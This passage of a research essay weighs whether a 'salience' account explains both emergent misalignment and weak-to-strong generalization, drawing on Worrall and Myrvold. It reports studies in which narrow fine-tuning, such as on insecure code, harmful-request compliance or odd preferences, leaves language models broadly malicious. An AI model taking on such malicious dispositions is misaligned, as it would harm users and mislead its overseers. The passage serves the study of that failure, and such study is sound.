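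Salience has a better predictive record on weak-to-strong generalization than on emergent misalignment. The experiments with pretraining checkpoints could have shown that readability makes no difference to students, but they and the overlap experiments on real datasets have the confounders described earlier. The experiments on artificial data tested the overlap account more severely, because easy-only examples might have helped the student on hard-only examples as much as overlap examples did.

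Cundy's forecast that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks is the most distinctive, because neither salience nor underfitting gives a reason to expect such a peak. Cundy published the forecast and the result together on 16 June 2025, so outsiders can't check which came first. Cundy also didn't specify the rank at which the peak would occur, but deserves credit for noting that the misalignment remaining at high ranks counts against the hypothesis. The peak did not recur in Drake and Eberstadt's later experiments, although their full fine-tuning results on insecure code fit Cundy's central idea.

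One advantage of Johnson's list is that other people later ran the tests. But some items were less risky than they look. When Johnson forecast that training on bad answers would do little to weaken refusals, Betley and colleagues had already reported that their insecure-code model was much less likely to comply with harmful requests than a model trained to comply. One of Betley's co-authors had also suggested in February 2025 that misbehaviour might spread from coding to adjacent contexts, because the models were more misaligned when questions came in a code template. Johnson's claim about resemblance therefore fit a pattern that was already known. Li and colleagues then went beyond that pattern by testing the claim with distances taken from the original models.

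The forecasts about base models were riskier and had mixed results, but they depend more on Johnson's premise about post-training than on underfitting. Checking whether longer training narrows misalignment tests underfitting more directly. When Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code for more than one pass, the log-probability of choosing a misaligned answer levelled off. Underfitting implies a decline, which could still come later.

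Several studies have tried to forecast misalignment from the original model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang et al.) tests its predictor on held-out questions. Li and colleagues chose the best layer after seeing the results, which is closer to fitting than predicting. Both studies forecast which questions will get bad answers, but not which datasets will cause misalignment.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model read sample rows from a dataset and score the data from 0 to 100 on several qualities. These include whether the examples teach a coherent misaligned character instead of isolated errors, whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional, and whether it reflects a broad attitude, such as disregard for the user. The criteria come from earlier research, so it is no surprise that they fit the earlier results. Forecasts for new datasets are a better test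 because they could turn out wrong. But the scores describe the training examples, not how salient a concept is in a particular model, so they can't explain why the same insecure code misaligned GPT-4o and left most open models aligned.

### The charge that the explanation can't fail

The most serious objection to the shared explanation is that researchers can choose the salient concept after seeing what the model does. They can say that malice was salient if the model becomes malicious, or that insecure code was salient if it only learns to write insecure code. Karl Popper made the same complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis, whose followers could adjust their explanations to fit any behaviour.

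Training models to comply with harmful requests has produced opposite results, and plausible explanations can accommodate both. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o acted considerably more aligned after such training than after training on insecure code. A defender of salience can say that doing what a user asks is poor evidence of malice. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained some internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, and that these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies the company hadn't intended. Evans suggests that helping people with bad activities probably generalizes to a somewhat bad disposition.

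Harmless data raise the same problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind misalignment research, reports that about 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after models were fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences, and about 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. An earlier study that used insecure code found about 4%. *Position* concludes that emergent misalignment doesn't require malicious content. A defender of the shared explanation could reply that the training brought out a perverse or provocative speaker, but could also have explained rates of zero by saying that odd tastes have nothing to do with malice.

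*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. A single concept of malice should produce similar patterns across models, unless the training data or the models affect how it shows. Assigning a different concept to each pattern adds another adjustable part to the explanation each time.

The argument uses salience to explain emergent misalignment, and emergent misalignment as evidence for salience. People often call this kind of reasoning circular, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the label is arguably wrong. Explaining something and being evidence for it are different relations, so neither claim has to prove the other. The problem is instead that the explanation has no further consequence that anyone could test.

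The shared explanation needs to predict a result that wasn't used to set its free parameters, the parts of a theory that have to be filled in from data. The philosopher John Worrall's account of such parameters shows why. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the theory with this wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. But if physicists use the wavelength to predict correctly what the same light will do in a new experiment, that result supports the theory directly. In the shared explanation, the free parameters are which concept is salient and how salient it is. Researchers can use emergent misalignment to set them, but the explanation then has to predict something other than emergent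 misalignment.

#### How far measuring in advance helps

The usual reply is that researchers can measure salience before fine-tuning, with linear probes or persona directions. This shows that salience is testable in principle. The persona-subspace experiment took its directions from the model before fine-tuning, and it could have failed if removing them had no effect on misalignment. Mehri and Schütze's ranking of relations by readability could also have failed, but it held up.

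The reply isn't yet enough to defend the explanation as a whole, because nobody has supplied the good definition of salience that Burns and colleagues asked for. A persona direction shows that a model represents reckless speakers, but not how readily training will bring them out. Removing the direction shows that fine-tuning depends on it, but doesn't measure its strength. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, says such a direction works like a dial for a trait and doesn't explain the model's full conception of something like evil.

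A model also represents a huge number of concepts that a probe could read, probably including insecure code, so measuring malice alone can't show which of them a dataset will bring out. To predict that, researchers would need to measure how salient malice is relative to the narrow alternative, on the same scale. They would also have to choose the layer, the probe and the list of candidate concepts in advance, because each choice made after seeing the results gives them another chance to find a match.

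In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans suggests that, given the pretraining data, a generally bad assistant is more probable than one that is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else. Researchers could try to estimate these prior probabilities from a base model. Without such an estimate, the main evidence that the generally bad assistant was more probable is that it appeared, which is the result the argument is supposed to explain.

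### What one cause adds to two

Another apparent advantage of the shared explanation is that it covers two results with one cause. Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, argues that a theory gains extra support this way only if it makes the results informative about each other, and that a common cause alone isn't enough.

Suppose two reports each list the results of ten coin tosses, and the lists are identical. The reports might describe the same ten tosses of a single fair coin, or separate tosses of two fair coins. Given the first list, the second is certain to match under the single-coin hypothesis but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching under the two-coin hypothesis. The match therefore favours the single-coin hypothesis by a factor of 1,024.

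Myrvold measures how informative two results $e_1$ and $e_2$ are about each other by

$$I(e_1,e_2)=\log_2\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1)}{P(e_2)}$$

This is zero if learning $e_1$ doesn't change the probability of $e_2$. If support for a hypothesis $h$ means the logarithm of its probability after the evidence divided by its probability before, then

$$\text{support from both}=\text{support from }e_1+\text{support from }e_2+\big[I(e_1,e_2\mid h)-I(e_1,e_2)\big]$$

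The term in brackets is what unification contributes. It is positive only if the two results are more informative about each other assuming $h$ than without that assumption.

Here is how this could work for the shared explanation. For each of several traits, researchers record whether a student recovers most of the performance gap from weak labels and whether the trait spreads widely after narrow training. Suppose each outcome has a 50% chance by itself, and consider two hypotheses with invented probabilities:

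| Outcome for one trait | Shared cause | Separate causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large gain and wide spread | 40% | 25% |
| Large gain only | 10% | 25% |
| Wide spread only | 10% | 25% |
| Neither | 40% | 25% |

Learning that the student made a large gain raises the chance of wide spread from 50% to 80% if the cause is shared, but leaves it at 50% if the causes are separate. Each trait on which the outcomes agree therefore multiplies the odds of a shared cause by 1.6, and each trait on which they disagree multiplies them by 0.4. Across ten independent traits, agreement on eight favours a shared cause by about 7 to 1, while agreement on only five favours separate causes by about 9 to 1.

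Pretraining is a cause of both results on almost any account, but a common cause doesn't guarantee numbers like those in the middle column. Pretraining might affect the two results through unrelated features of the model. Every figure in the table would then be 25%, and testing more traits would give no reason to prefer the shared explanation to its rivals.

*A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, by Myrvold, uses planetary astronomy as its main example of a unifying explanation that predicts. From Earth, planets sometimes appear to move backwards. In Copernicus's system, the orbital periods of Earth and the other planets determine the time between these reversals, whereas Ptolemy's system treats that time as independent of how long a planet takes to go around the sky. Under Copernicus's system, measurements of one therefore predict the other. For the shared explanation to do the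 same, one measurement of salience would have to determine both the PGR and the spread of a trait.

Defenders of separate causes could add the assumption that overlap and resemblance happen to rank traits in the same order. Their explanation would then fit a matching ranking equally well, but it would rely on an unlikely coincidence. In the coin example, the hypothesis that two separate coins happened to give identical results fits as well as the single-coin hypothesis, but it starts out 1,024 times less probable than the hypothesis of two coins with no such condition.

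The two original results add little by this standard. Everyone in the field now knows both, so learning one can't change what anyone expects of the other. Earlier expectations are more informative. Weak-to-strong generalization had been public for over a year when the surveyed experts failed to anticipate emergent misalignment. Someone who believed in salience might have done slightly better, but only by guessing that malice was the relevant concept. While the choice of concept remains open, a student model's success at classifying film reviews is almost no evidence about whether training on insecure code will make a model malicious.

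Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) object in *Unification and Surprise* that Myrvold's standard relies on too narrow a view of what counts as evidence. Even Myrvold accepts that a common origin can be a good reason to investigate a hypothesis, because the hypothesis, if true, would deepen our understanding of both results.
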